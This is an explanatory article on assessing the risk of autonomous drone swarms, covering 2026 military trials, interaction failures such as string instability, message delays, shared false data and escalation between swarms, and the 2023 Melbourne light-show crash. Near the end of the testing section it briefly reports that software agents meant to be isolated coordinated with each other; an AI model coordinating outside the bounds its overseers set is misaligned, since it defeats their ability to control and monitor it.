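# Judging the risk of deploying autonomous drone swarms when their interactions cannot be fully anticipated

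## What is an autonomous drone swarm, and what does judging its risk involve?

An autonomous drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that exchange information and adjust to one another without a human directing each one. Most are small aircraft, but they can also be land or sea vehicles. Armed forces want swarms largely because ordinary drones need so many people to operate them. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (The Straits Times, reprinted from The Economist, March 2026) reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path. With a swarm, one person sets a task for many drones, and software divides the work among them.

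That last step also introduces a new kind of accident. Engineers can test-fly a single drone until few surprises remain. But twenty drones reacting to one another, to gusts of wind and to an enemy jamming their radios can get into far more situations than anyone can test beforehand. An army that waits until it has seen them all will never use the swarm, so someone has to decide whether to deploy it with incomplete knowledge of how it will behave.

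People use the word "swarm" for many things that do not fit the definition. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), from a Ukrainian defence outlet, calls it one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine and gives Russia's large attacks with Shahed drones as the standard example. A better term for these is massed drones, meaning many drones that are launched together but do not coordinate in flight. An older article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts earlier attacks on Saudi oil fields and a Russian airbase in the same category. It also excludes public light shows, because although hundreds of drones can form a picture together, each one follows a pre-written routine.

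A swarm's risk cannot be judged by testing single drones or checking flight paths in advance, because what one drone does depends on what the others have just done. For massed drones, tests on single drones are enough to predict losses, leaving aside a fault that all of them share. If one in a hundred fails, a launch of two hundred loses about two. For a light show, the organisers can check every flight path against every other before take-off.

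Outsiders often can't tell a swarm from a group of drones launched together. On 12 November 2026, at the Grafenwöhr range in Germany, a US Army ground robot launched 18 drones that attacked a practice target. The headline of 24tv.ua's *Американський наземний робот запустив рій із 18 дронів-камікадзе* calls this a swarm, but the article says that the Army has not disclosed how the drones shared data or whether they could divide targets among themselves, so outsiders can confirm only a group launch of autonomous attack drones.

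### Central and distributed coordination

Under central coordination, a single program collects every drone's position, plans a route for each one, and sends it out. The program usually runs on a ground station, but sometimes on a lead vehicle. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes roughly this sort of system, used to carry cargo to the front. The operator marks the destination area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click, and takes manual control only in the final minutes to complete the delivery. Such a system is a borderline case of a swarm, because the central program does most of the adjusting rather than the drones.

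Under distributed coordination, each drone runs the same rules, broadcasts its position and intended action, and picks its next action based on what it receives from the others, so no single drone or station holds the plan. Business Standard reports that Tashi Network and DroneVerse tried this near Delhi in June 2026. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, one drone had to return with a low battery, and the remaining drones divided its share of the area among themselves. In a simulated attack, the drones reported a detected target to a human operator, waited for approval, and then arranged the rest of the mission without further instructions. In such a system, the human sets the goal and the boundaries and decides whether to strike, while the software determines which drone strikes, from where and in what order.

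A central plan is easier to inspect because the operator can review the whole plan before takeoff. But an enemy who jams the link or destroys the station may leave the whole group without instructions. Distributed groups cope better with jamming, though the Lowy Institute's article notes that humans have less control over them. It adds that the operator and swarm can lose coordination, and that swarms whose members respond only to nearby units are inherently unpredictable. Designers can combine the two methods, using a central planner for the approach and local rules for avoiding collisions.

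### How a group can go wrong

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions between drones and is not programmed into any single one. Starlings are the usual example. No bird leads the flock, and its shape results from simple rules that every bird follows. Buyers pay for swarms to get this kind of behaviour. Drones that each keep a set distance and match their neighbours' speed may flow around an obstacle, although no line of code describes that manoeuvre. But in some untested conditions, the same rules can make the drones bunch together in a narrow street.

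An interaction failure is a harmful outcome caused by how the drones affect one another, even though each follows its own rules correctly. Russia's V2U attack drone shows how this could happen. The Straits Times explains that each V2U has wings of a different colour, which mark its place in a queue. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next, and a drone that sees its predecessor miss takes over that target. But if a drone loses sight of its predecessor, it may jump the queue and take its followers with it, even when nothing has broken. This is also an example of a cascade, a failure that spreads because each affected drone disturbs others.

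A common-mode failure looks similar to a cascade from the ground, but it occurs when the same fault or condition disables or misleads many drones at once, without any drone having to influence another. Examples include jamming of a navigation signal they all rely on, or a bug in software they all carry. Cutting the links between drones may stop a cascade, but it will not fix a bug that every drone has on board.

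The outcome people fear most is unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that the human operators did not intend to target. Any of the failures above can lead to it, but a recognition error in a single drone can too. An unintended engagement is therefore not by itself evidence that the swarm's interactions went wrong.

### Probability, consequence and the failures nobody has listed

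Risk combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it does. If someone has listed the possible failures, and failure number *i* has probability $p_i$ per mission and causes harm $c_i$, the expected harm per mission is

$$R = \sum_i p_i \, c_i$$

If a collision destroys one $5,000 drone in every fifty missions, the average loss is $100 per mission, which most armies would accept. A strike on friendly soldiers once in 100,000 missions is harder to include in that average, because few people would accept a price for it. A commander also wants to know how bad the worst day could be, as well as the average. It therefore helps to assess a system's damage potential separately, meaning the harm it could do while failing before anyone can stop it.

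The larger difficulty is estimating how likely each failure is. For some failures, the probability is approximately known. A manufacturer that has run thousands of identical motors for thousands of hours can state how often one stops, and a motor in a swarm wears out much like any other.

There may be only a handful of flights from which to estimate how often drones in a new group collide, so the estimate will be imprecise. A group that collides in one flight out of twenty still has about a 60% chance of completing ten flights without a collision (0.95^10), and those ten flights would make it look safer than it is. More flights make the estimate more precise, provided that they resemble the intended use.

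A failure that nobody has listed has no term in the sum, which has the same effect as setting its probability to zero. Further flights help only if the failure occurs during them, or if somebody notices something odd and thinks it through. Swarms are hard to assess because so much of their risk comes from such failures. Their parts may have long track records even though the interactions between them have none, and a software update or a new type of vehicle can create new interactions.

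The Lowy Institute's article goes further, stating that nobody can validate or verify the collective behaviour of swarms. That seems too strong for a centrally planned group, whose routes an engineer can compare before take-off. It is more accurate for drones that respond only to their neighbours.

Several people have to judge this risk, and each knows different things. The developer knows the code, the simulator and the flight logs, including those of flights that went badly, but also has a product to sell. Military testers see real vehicles fly, though only in the weather, jamming and group sizes their range allows. They can best state the operating limits, the conditions within which trials have shown the system to work. The commander knows where friendly troops and civilians currently are and what would be lost by not using the drones, but usually cannot inspect the software. The minister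 who decides whether the force should have swarms at all mostly reads summaries. As a result, the developer and testers know most about the probabilities, while the commander knows most about the consequences.

### Trials and programmes at the end of 2026

The United States has the most visible programmes. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs Swarm Forge, which brings companies and military operators together at test events called Crucibles. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists the 25 firms picked from a record 133 submissions for a Crucible due on 22–26 June in Florida. The announcement includes a general promise of human oversight but does not give the number of drones.

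The Pentagon's other effort, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is software that would let one operator run a mixed fleet in the air, on land and at sea. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes a competition worth up to $100 million, in which live tests get harder each round and the department will publish results only after the competition ends. Operators are to give orders in plain language. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* gives the example of an order to hold position and save battery until a threat crosses a named line.

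Of the two, the orchestrator's risk is harder to judge. It is meant to make vehicles work as one unit even though nobody built them to cooperate. Each manufacturer knows its own vehicle and the orchestrator's developer knows the orchestrator, but there may be no expert in how they interact. The software can also misinterpret a commander's plain-language orders. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reports that the Pentagon plans a separate command for autonomous warfare, which still needs approval from Congress.

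Accounts of individual trials vary in how independent they are of the equipment's sellers. The best account is from a Bloomberg reporter who watched the US firm Auterion, a Swarm Forge participant, fly five quadcopters into a tank on a Maryland farm. The Russian-language outlet RTVI and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) relay her August report.

Official statements come next. The agencies that issue them are independent of the manufacturers but hardly neutral about their own programmes. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, published one on the British Army's trials, and Mediafax's *Noul război* adds a joint British, American and Australian experiment on Salisbury Plain. The US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, both described a test of four ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort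 Knox* and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* report that test. The account of the Indian trial comes from the two companies themselves.

| Trial (2026) | Vehicles | Did they coordinate? | Who decided on force? | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge, Crucible 2, June | No figure | The event was to test this | "Human oversight", no detail | Official announcement (Jamison) |
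| Auterion demonstration, reported in August | 5 aircraft | Flew in formation, struck in turn | Operator chose the tank and five aiming points | Reporter on site (RTVI, InternetUA) |
| Orchestrator competition, from January | No figure | One operator tasks a mixed fleet | Operator assigns tasks; no detail on strikes | Official statements (ExecutiveGov) |
| DARPA, Fort Knox, 15 October | 4 ground vehicles, 3 of them carrying a drone | Moved in supporting roles; method unclear | Operator approved the simulated shot | Official accounts (OKDIARIO, Tom's Hardware) |
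| British Army, 8 weeks of experiments | 8 aircraft | Yes, under collective control | No mention of strikes | Official statement (Dstl) |
| Salisbury Plain, June | Up to 6 aircraft launched at once | Yes, software coordinated the search | No mention of strikes | Press report (Mediafax) |
| Delhi region, June | Several teams, no figure | Yes, drone to drone | Operator authorised the strike phase | The two makers (Business Standard) |

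"A human approved the strike" can describe quite different arrangements. At Fort Knox, the operator received each detection as a cropped image of what the robot had seen, and the vehicles were not to fire until the operator told them to. In Maryland, the operator selected five patches of pixels on the tank in the lead drone's picture, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own, and would have followed the tank if it had moved. Near Delhi, approval allowed a whole phase of the mission to begin. A minister who read that phrase in a briefing on each system would not learn how long the approval lasts or whether anyone can withdraw it.

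The Maryland flight also shows how little coordination a swarm may need. In the final run, each drone was locked onto its own patch of the tank and may have needed little or nothing from the others. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told The Economist that the firm's Nemyx software lets drones attack targets in order of priority and reassigns a lost drone's target. That would be real coordination, but the description comes from the company that makes the software.

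Makers claim much larger swarms than the trials have shown. Among the trials above that report a number and clearly describe coordination, the largest used eight vehicles, which form 28 pairs that could affect each other. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, says it has tested groups of up to 25, which form 300 pairs. Swarm Defense (2026), an American firm that grew out of a light-show business, claims in a press release that one operator can control thousands of drones without collisions. Lockheed Martin says its defensive swarm held formation in a September exercise while some drones temporarily lost their connection.

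Hardly any of this material concerns failure. OKDIARIO points out that nobody has published hits, misses or response times for the Fort Knox test. Dstl reports that its trials let the Army judge whether the systems could complete representative battlefield tasks, but its statement gives no details of how often or in what way they failed. The Indian trial lasted 72 hours and covered 20,000 square metres, equivalent to a square about 140 metres on a side. Whatever such trials prove statistically, they provide almost no public evidence on interaction failures.

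### Evidence from combat

Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, state flatly that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. The Lowy Institute's article held that no state or armed group was capable of operational swarms. Newer reports show that this is out of date, but they support a more modest claim than the word "swarm" suggests.

The Straits Times credits Israel with the first combat swarm, in Gaza in 2021, but adds that it is unclear how the drones communicated. Swarmer's first reported success came in September 2025, when a single operator controlled one scout and two bombers, using the scout to find a target that the bombers then engaged automatically. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets attack drones fly to an area by themselves and circle there in radio contact with one another until the operator assigns them targets. A National Guard operator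 with the call-sign Samosud, who has used Pasika, says it has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults.

Larger figures do not necessarily show that drones operated as swarms. According to RTVI, Meier puts the number of autonomous strikes in Ukraine by drones with Auterion's technology at about 6,000. This is the company's own count, and a single drone can carry out an autonomous strike alone. On 13 March 2026 Russian commentators described Ukrainian attacks with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and The Economist said only that swarms may have played a role. Massed drones that were not operating as a swarm would explain the number just as well.

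So groups of three drones, and perhaps somewhat more, have very probably fought with some coordination. There is no comparable evidence of tens of drones coordinating in combat. In March 2026, some Ukrainian analysts thought mature swarms of that size were still two or three years away, mainly because mesh networks, the radio links that drones use to share data, are hard to scale up.

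## How can drones that each work properly fail as a group?

Among the trials above that clearly showed coordination, the largest used eight vehicles, but makers promise far larger groups. Several kinds of interaction failure get worse as a group grows, so a large group may crash even though a small one running the same software flies without trouble. Other kinds can occur with only two drones and a slow radio link.

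### Errors that grow along a line

Suppose that twenty drones fly in single file, 10 m apart, and that each one steers only by its distance to the drone in front. A gust pushes the first drone 1 m out of place. The second drone measures the change in the gap, takes a moment to respond and overshoots, ending up 1.2 m out of place. The third responds to that larger movement and ends up 1.44 m out. If every drone overcorrects by the same factor $g$, the error at drone number $n$ is

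$$e_n = g^{\,n-1} e_1$$

With $g = 1.2$, the fifth drone is about 2 m out of place, well within the 10 m gap between drones. The fourteenth is out of place by more than the whole gap, and the twentieth by 32 m. The swarm therefore passes a test with five drones but fails in a flight of twenty, although every drone measured its gap correctly and responded as designed.

Control engineers call a line string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass along it. Riehl, Hufstedler and colleagues (2021), in *String stability of energy-saving aircraft formations*, give the exact condition. They treat a disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations and calculate how much each aircraft enlarges each of them. If $T(j\omega)$ is the ratio between the error in one gap and the error in the gap ahead, for an oscillation of frequency $\omega$, then a line of aircraft whose individual controls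 are stable is string stable when

$$\sup_{\omega} |T(j\omega)| \le 1$$

Errors must not grow from one drone to the next at any frequency. If the ratio between the errors of successive drones is above 1 at even one frequency, errors at that frequency grow exponentially along the line. The factor of 1.2 in the example is such a ratio. The problem may not appear during a flight on a calm day, because the air may hardly disturb the drones at that frequency.

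The clearest measurements come from cars. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, much as each drone in the example follows its neighbour. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models over more than 1,200 miles and found that none was string stable. They then drove seven cars of one model, all using cruise control, in a line behind a lead car of a different make. When the lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each car behind braked harder than the one in front, until the last had slowed by 25 mph and its cruise control switched off. The drop in speed grew by a factor of about 1.23 per car, close to the factor in the drone example. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) repeats the warning that commercial systems are not necessarily string stable.

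Gunter and colleagues had already predicted the instability from tests with two cars, by fitting a model to the way the rear car responded. Drone testers could do the same. A short line is enough to reveal that errors grow, provided that testers measure the ratio of errors from one drone to the next rather than only checking for collisions. But the model underestimated the effect. The last car in the line of eight slowed to just under 34 mph in the simulation, but to below 25 mph in the real test.

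An unstable line may still be usable if it is short. Riehl and colleagues describe an earlier control design for F/A-18 fighters that was string unstable but gave an acceptably smooth ride with up to seven aircraft. Its designers suggested that one could tolerate the instability in small formations. That is reasonable as long as the maximum number of aircraft becomes one of the system's operating limits and nobody treats success with seven as a reason to add an eighth.

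Designers can also remove the instability. Riehl and colleagues list several ways to do this, including leaving wider gaps at higher speeds and making each drone follow the leader as well as its nearest neighbour. Wider gaps take up more room but need no radio. When every drone follows the leader, the leader's errors reach the twentieth drone in one step instead of nineteen, but the leader usually has to broadcast its position. If an enemy jams that broadcast and the drones fall back on watching only their neighbours, a formation that was stable in trials may become unstable in combat.

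In a stable formation, by contrast, variations in speed shrink from the leader back. In an experiment reported in *Safety-Critical Formation Control of Non-Holonomic Multi-Robot Systems in Communication-Limited Environments* (2024), the leading robot's speed varied by 0.415 m/s, that of the two robots behind it by 0.12 m/s, and that of the one behind them by 0.035 m/s. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) defines stability with bounds that do not depend on the number of vehicles, so operators can add or remove some without upsetting the rest. A proof that a swarm is stable in this sense would be worth more to an army than many five-drone flights, if the real drones behave like the ones in the proof.

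### Late and lost messages

Drones that share their plans can still collide if a plan arrives late. In many distributed systems, each drone plans its own path, broadcasts it, and treats the paths it receives as obstacles. Suppose two drones need to pass the same street corner. The first picks a path around it and broadcasts that path. Before the message arrives, the second checks the paths it has received, finds the corner free, and picks a path through the same spot. Both checked for conflicts correctly, but the second used information that was a fraction of a second old.

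*Robust MADER* (Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such delays matter. In its simulations, ten drones started on a circle 10 m in radius and swapped places across it, 100 times at each of five delays. With an earlier planner called MADER, whose safety guarantee assumes instant messages, 95% of the runs were free of collisions when the researchers added no delay. The other 5% had collisions because the computer itself took a little time to pass messages on. With 300 milliseconds of added delay, in which a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 3 m, the share of collision-free runs fell to 70%.

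The remedy is to make each drone wait before switching to a new path. The drone broadcasts the new path but keeps flying the old one, which is known to be safe, and switches only if no conflict is detected during a set waiting time. If that time is at least as long as the longest message delay, at least one drone in any conflicting pair will detect the conflict in time. No simulated run with this method had a collision, but the drones were slower. In a separate test with moving obstacles, the average trip took 15.8 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds under MADER, and in a few other runs the drones blocked one another and got stuck.

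This guarantee depends on knowing the longest possible message delay. In flights with up to six real drones, Kondo and colleagues set the waiting time at 50 milliseconds, but delays on the direct drone-to-drone network exceeded that limit about a quarter of the time. The drones still did not collide, but the guarantee did not apply at those moments. An army can measure delays on its own test range, but an enemy with a jammer can strongly affect them in combat.

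The method also does not cover messages that never arrive. Losing some messages may do little harm up to a point. *MacroSwarm* (2024), which presents a way of programming swarms, tested a simulated V-shaped formation with increasing message loss. The formation held until the loss rate reached 0.4, and beyond that it became much less stable. Testing only at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have given no sign of this. Testers therefore need to raise the loss rate until the formation breaks, and record the rate at which it does.

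### One mistake that many drones repeat

The messages may arrive on time and still contain a mistake. Suppose that one drone's recognition software mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher. In the area it is searching, one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. The software flags 90% of the launchers it sees and 5% of the other vehicles. After one report, the probability that the vehicle really is a launcher is

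$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%$$

If three drones each looked at the vehicle and flagged it, and their errors were independent, the probability would rise to about 98%. If only the first drone looked, and two neighbours copied its report into the shared picture and passed it on, the correct figure would still be 15%. Software that counts the three messages as three sightings would show 98% in both cases, and an operator who wants confirmation before approving a strike would see three drones in agreement.

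Designers can prevent this double counting by labelling each report with the drone that made it and the image it came from. But labels don't make separate observations independent. If all the drones carry the same recognition software, they may all misidentify the same odd-looking tractor. Sending more drones to look would not help much with this kind of error, called a common-mode failure.

The best experimental evidence on shared false data concerns drones' positions. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) examines what happens when one drone has a false position and shares it with the rest of the swarm. Their two software tools, together called SwarmFuzz, search simulated missions for cases in which this makes other drones crash.

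The researchers tried two published sets of swarm rules. Under the Vicsek rules, the drones flew to a destination about 230 m away, past one obstacle. Under the Olfati-Saber rules, they explored a 300 m square containing 14 obstacles. The groups had 5, 10 or 15 drones, and the false position was 5 or 10 m from the true one. For each combination of rules, group size and position error, the tools searched 100 missions. Without false data, no mission ended in a collision. The researchers counted a failure only if a drone other than the misinformed one crashed or got stuck, and they ignored crashes that the misinformed drone caused directly.

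Swarm rules have to balance several aims, such as reaching the destination, keeping formation and avoiding obstacles. In the Vicsek missions, a drone moved to restore its distance from the misinformed one, and this outweighed its obstacle avoidance. The responding drone's position data were correct, and it applied its rules correctly. The designers' balance between these aims worked in normal flight but failed when one neighbour was a few metres out of position.

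The first tool found a failure in 48.8% of the Vicsek missions on average and in none of the Olfati-Saber ones. The second found failures in 60.2% and 86.5% respectively. Its success rose with the size of the group:

| Drones in the group | Vicsek rules, 5 m error | Vicsek rules, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber rules, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber rules, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
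| 10 | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

These percentages measure how often a deliberate search found at least one way to make a mission fail, so 86.5% is not the chance that a swarm would crash if one drone had a bad position reading. The result depends heavily on the search method. For five drones under Vicsek rules with a 10 m error, the first tool found failures in 49% of missions, while a random search found them in 8%. An accidental error is more like the random search, because nobody has picked the worst drone and moment for it.

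The study is more worrying for anyone who relies on a search that found no failures. A developer who ran only the first tool could have concluded that the Olfati-Saber rules were safe, but the second tool then found failures in most missions of the same kind.

The table doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of crowding. All the groups started within the same 50 m range, so the larger ones were more crowded, and the researchers attributed much of the size effect to this. Fifteen drones spread over a wider area might do better. The simulations also left out wind, and under both sets of rules the drones used only satellite positions to avoid collisions. Drones that can see obstacles with a camera might avoid some of these crashes.

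### Evasive moves that force others to move

Drones with perfect information can still get in one another's way. A drone that swerves to avoid one neighbour may enter the path of another, which then has to swerve too. Air-traffic researchers have studied these chain reactions because they limit how many aircraft can share an area without a controller. Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, count conflicts, meaning cases in which two aircraft are on course to come too close. They simulate the same traffic twice, once with aircraft that ignore conflicts and once with aircraft that avoid them, and compare the totals using a measure called the Domino Effect Parameter:

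$$\text{DEP} = \frac{C_{\text{with avoidance}}}{C_{\text{without}}} - 1 \approx \frac{\rho}{\rho_{\max} - \rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of aircraft per unit of area, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the density at which the chain reactions would never end. At half the maximum density the parameter is 1, so avoidance doubles the number of conflicts. At 80% it is 4, and at 95% it is 19. A group can therefore grow for a long time with little visible effect, and then adding only a few more drones can sharply increase the number of conflicts.

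The maximum density depends on how the aircraft avoid one another. In the model, it falls if they have to keep farther apart or look farther ahead. If small detours add little to the distance flown, doubling the look-ahead time roughly halves the maximum density, because each aircraft reacts to more neighbours that might have passed safely anyway. Making every drone more cautious may therefore make the group less stable. More conflicts do not necessarily mean more collisions, since the aircraft may resolve them all, but resolving each one uses time and battery power.

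The formula describes aircraft flying in all directions at one height, but most swarms do not fly that way en route to a target. Drones heading the same way at the same speed have few conflicts. The formula becomes more relevant when they converge on a target, turn back together, or split up around a building. Designers can reduce conflicts by assigning different heights or having drones join the attack one at a time.

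*Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) describes a chain reaction in which simulated aircraft, by avoiding one another, all returned to their original situation and then repeated the same moves without end. Of the three methods it compared, only one, called implicit resolution, produced such loops; planning the whole traffic pattern in advance did not. Aircraft caught in a loop like this break no separation rule, so a test that counts only collisions would record a success even as their batteries ran down.

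### When two swarms meet

An army that has tested its own swarm still cannot test how it will interact with the enemy's. Suppose one side programs its swarm to spread out and send two drones forward whenever unknown drones come within 500 m. The other side programs its swarm to treat this manoeuvre as the start of an attack and send more drones in reply. Both sides mean their rules to be defensive, but if two patrols meet by accident near a border, the rules may start a fight that neither government ordered. If each response is 1.2 times as strong as the one before, the twentieth is 32 times as strong as the first, as in the line of drones. With a response every two seconds, the swarms reach the twentieth in less than forty seconds.

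Hälterlein (2025) notes in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* that critics of military swarms expect interactions within and between swarms to make unpredictable events, and therefore escalation, more likely. There seems to be no public account of two real swarms fighting each other, so this remains a forecast. People who make this forecast usually rely on an analogy with the stock market.

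On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, as automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that combat could similarly turn into a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other faster than people can step in. As in the crash, each side's rules might look sensible to the people who wrote them.

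The analogy does not extend to stopping a failure. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. In 2010, a five-second automatic pause in an important futures market helped to end the fall. Scharre points out that war has no equivalent way to call a time-out. A military also cannot undo a strike the way exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades after the fall.

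In another respect, the analogy makes swarms look more dangerous than they are. A trading program can place thousands of orders in the time a drone needs to cross a field. Drones have to fly to their targets, and they run out of battery power and warheads, so a fight between two small swarms would probably end on its own. The greater danger is that commanders on both sides could then conclude that the other attacked deliberately and respond with larger weapons. Scharre himself does not expect battles between swarms of thousands for several decades.

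An army could lower the risk by making its swarm wait, or ask an operator, before responding to unknown drones, but it would then lose more drones to an enemy whose swarm does not wait. Scharre expects this pressure to push armies towards faster reactions even if they would prefer to keep people involved. The strength of the pressure will depend on how much a few seconds matter, which is a great deal when intercepting a missile and often very little on a border patrol.

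### Why nobody can test every combination

Testing every case in advance would catch all these failures, but the number of cases grows too quickly with the size of the group. A group of $n$ drones contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 drones form 45 pairs and 500 form 124,750. The light show that lost most of its drones over Melbourne's Docklands in 2023 used about 500.

Counting pairs of drones understates the number of possible interactions, because each drone can be doing different things. Suppose each drone has six modes: searching, following, attacking, avoiding, returning and waiting for orders. Ten drones then have $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, combinations of modes. A simulated mission in the study by Yao and colleagues took about two minutes, so one computer would need about 230 years to run each combination once, and a thousand computers would need about three months. For twenty drones,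 the same thousand computers would need about 14 million years. This count leaves out the drones' positions, the wind and the delays in their messages.

Testing is less hopeless than the raw number of combinations suggests, because many of them are harmless or equivalent, though some scholars argue that accidents are bound to happen in systems with so many possible interactions (normal accident theory). If the drones are identical and only the number in each mode matters, the 60 million combinations shrink to 3,003. The software can rule out others, for example by never letting a drone attack while it is returning. Distance also reduces the number of interactions. If each of 500 drones is close enough to affect only six others, about 1,500 pairs matter instead of 124,750.

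Sometimes a proof can reduce the cases even further. Kondo and colleagues argue that if no two drones using their planner can collide, no group of them can, so they need to examine only two drones. They divide each drone's planning into stages, which gives 12 possible cases for when one drone sends its path and when the other receives it. They show that in each case that can occur, one of the two drones detects the conflict. The result holds for any number of drones, as long as no message takes longer to arrive than the waiting time.

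Some surprises are harmless. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* points out that a swarm can become more reliable overall while its individual drones become less predictable. In a search, for instance, it may be impossible to say which drone will take over from one with a low battery, but the commander hardly needs to know as long as one always takes over.

Testers therefore depend on grouping cases together, but it is hard to know when they can. Someone who tested the twenty-drone line two drones at a time would find each error only 20% larger than the one before, and might well accept that. Pair tests would also miss a swerve that sends a third drone towards a fourth. Checking drones in pairs works for Kondo and colleagues because their drones keep flying paths they have already checked until a new one is safe, but it doesn't work when each drone's movement changes what the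 next one does.

Grouping also requires designers to know every way one drone can affect another. Besides exchanging messages, drones can push each other with the air from their rotors, interfere with each other's radios, or block a camera's view. Unplanned links can also arise in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that software agents meant to be isolated had coordinated with each other.

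## What happened when real groups of uncrewed vehicles failed?

The best-documented failures of large drone groups happened at public light shows. These accidents show how a single cause can disable hundreds of drones at once, and how falling drones can bring down others. They provide no evidence about the unexpected decisions that coordinating drones might make, because show drones fly fixed paths and do not form a swarm. The US Navy has had accidents with uncrewed boats that are closer to a swarm, but much less information about those accidents is public.

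### Melbourne Docklands, 14 July 2023

On a windy winter evening, a pilot launched 500 small quadcopters from a Melbourne wharf for a ten-minute show before a football match. Of these, 427 ended up in the harbour. The control computer had been recording its screen and the voices of the people around it, so investigators could follow the failure almost second by second. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, gives this sequence:

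| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command, which starts a ten-second countdown |
| 15 seconds after the first take-off | 45 drones show errors |
| Next 30 seconds | Another 78 drones show as out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The group starts flying from the wharf towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | A command to hold position fails because the pilot has not selected any drones |
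| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every drone still connected |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The cause was wind. The manufacturer's limit for these drones was 8 m/s, but the computer showed 9.9 m/s twenty seconds after the launch command, and the reading rose to 18.5 m/s over the harbour. A quadcopter resists wind by tilting into it, which leaves less of its thrust to keep it in the air. The flight logs show that the drones tilted by up to 53 degrees, an angle at which only about 60% of the thrust points upwards, and that their motors were already at full power. The hold command therefore reached the drones but could not keep them in the air, and most sank into the water while still under the command to hold position.

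This was mainly a common-mode failure, since the same wind overpowered each drone separately. It was also partly a cascade. The drones had taken off into ten layers of fifty, and camera footage showed some from the upper layers falling into the lower ones and colliding. The ATSB doesn't give the number of collisions, so nobody can say how many drones would have survived if they had been farther apart.

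The drones flew as little as 1.5 m apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. They relied entirely on each being in the right place at the right time. The computer reported a drone as out of position once it was more than 0.8 m from its target, so two neighbours drifting towards each other could collide before either triggered the warning.

The warnings also worked badly for a group. Under the operator's instructions, the pilot was supposed to monitor an out-of-position error and intervene only if the drone kept drifting farther away. That makes sense for one drone, but 123 drones, a quarter of the group, had shown errors before the group left the wharf, and the software listed them in separate boxes as if they were unrelated. The copilot noticed more than 50 such errors at 18:30:42. The pilot first tried to stop the group a minute later, when it was already over the harbour. A warning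 based on how many drones had the same error might have shown much sooner that something was affecting all of them.

A recent software update had added a wind reading to the corner of the screen, but neither pilot knew about it, and no alarm sounded when the wind passed the limit. The pilot later said that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the reading. The ATSB concluded that the missing alarm increased the risk but did not contribute to the accident. It reasoned that an alarm would have had to draw the pilots' attention both to the reading and to the fact that it was too high, and that nobody could tell whether it would have done so. This standard seems strict, because a loud warning that the wind was over the limit would have made sense even to someone who had never noticed the reading. The investigators recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm.

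### Why the pilot launched anyway

The danger was foreseeable. The forecast for an airport about 11 km away gave winds of 18 knots (about 9 m/s) with gusts of 28 knots (about 14 m/s), both above the drones' limit. The crew's last reading on the wharf was 7 m/s. The pilot pointed out that the wind would probably be stronger at the show's altitude. The copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock. Nobody measured the wind again in the remaining 13 minutes.

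Flying a single drone to the height of the show would very probably have revealed the problem. The company's wind plan allowed for such a test flight, but the plan was an appendix to a longer document, and the checklists the crew used did not mention it. Both pilots said they had not known the appendix was there. The checklist called for wind readings every five minutes, but only "if the pilot has capacity".

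A test with one drone would have been enough to reveal the wind problem, because wind acts on each drone separately. That test would not have revealed errors that grow along a line of drones, or any other failure that needs several drones.

The pilot also had strong reasons to go ahead. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes and, according to the company, had refused a later slot. The client wanted an answer, and the company's new chief executive had travelled to Melbourne to watch. The copilot was the company's chief pilot, and so outranked the pilot, who was supposed to be in charge of the flight. The pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show to avoid a boat's mast, which someone familiar with the software could have done in about five.

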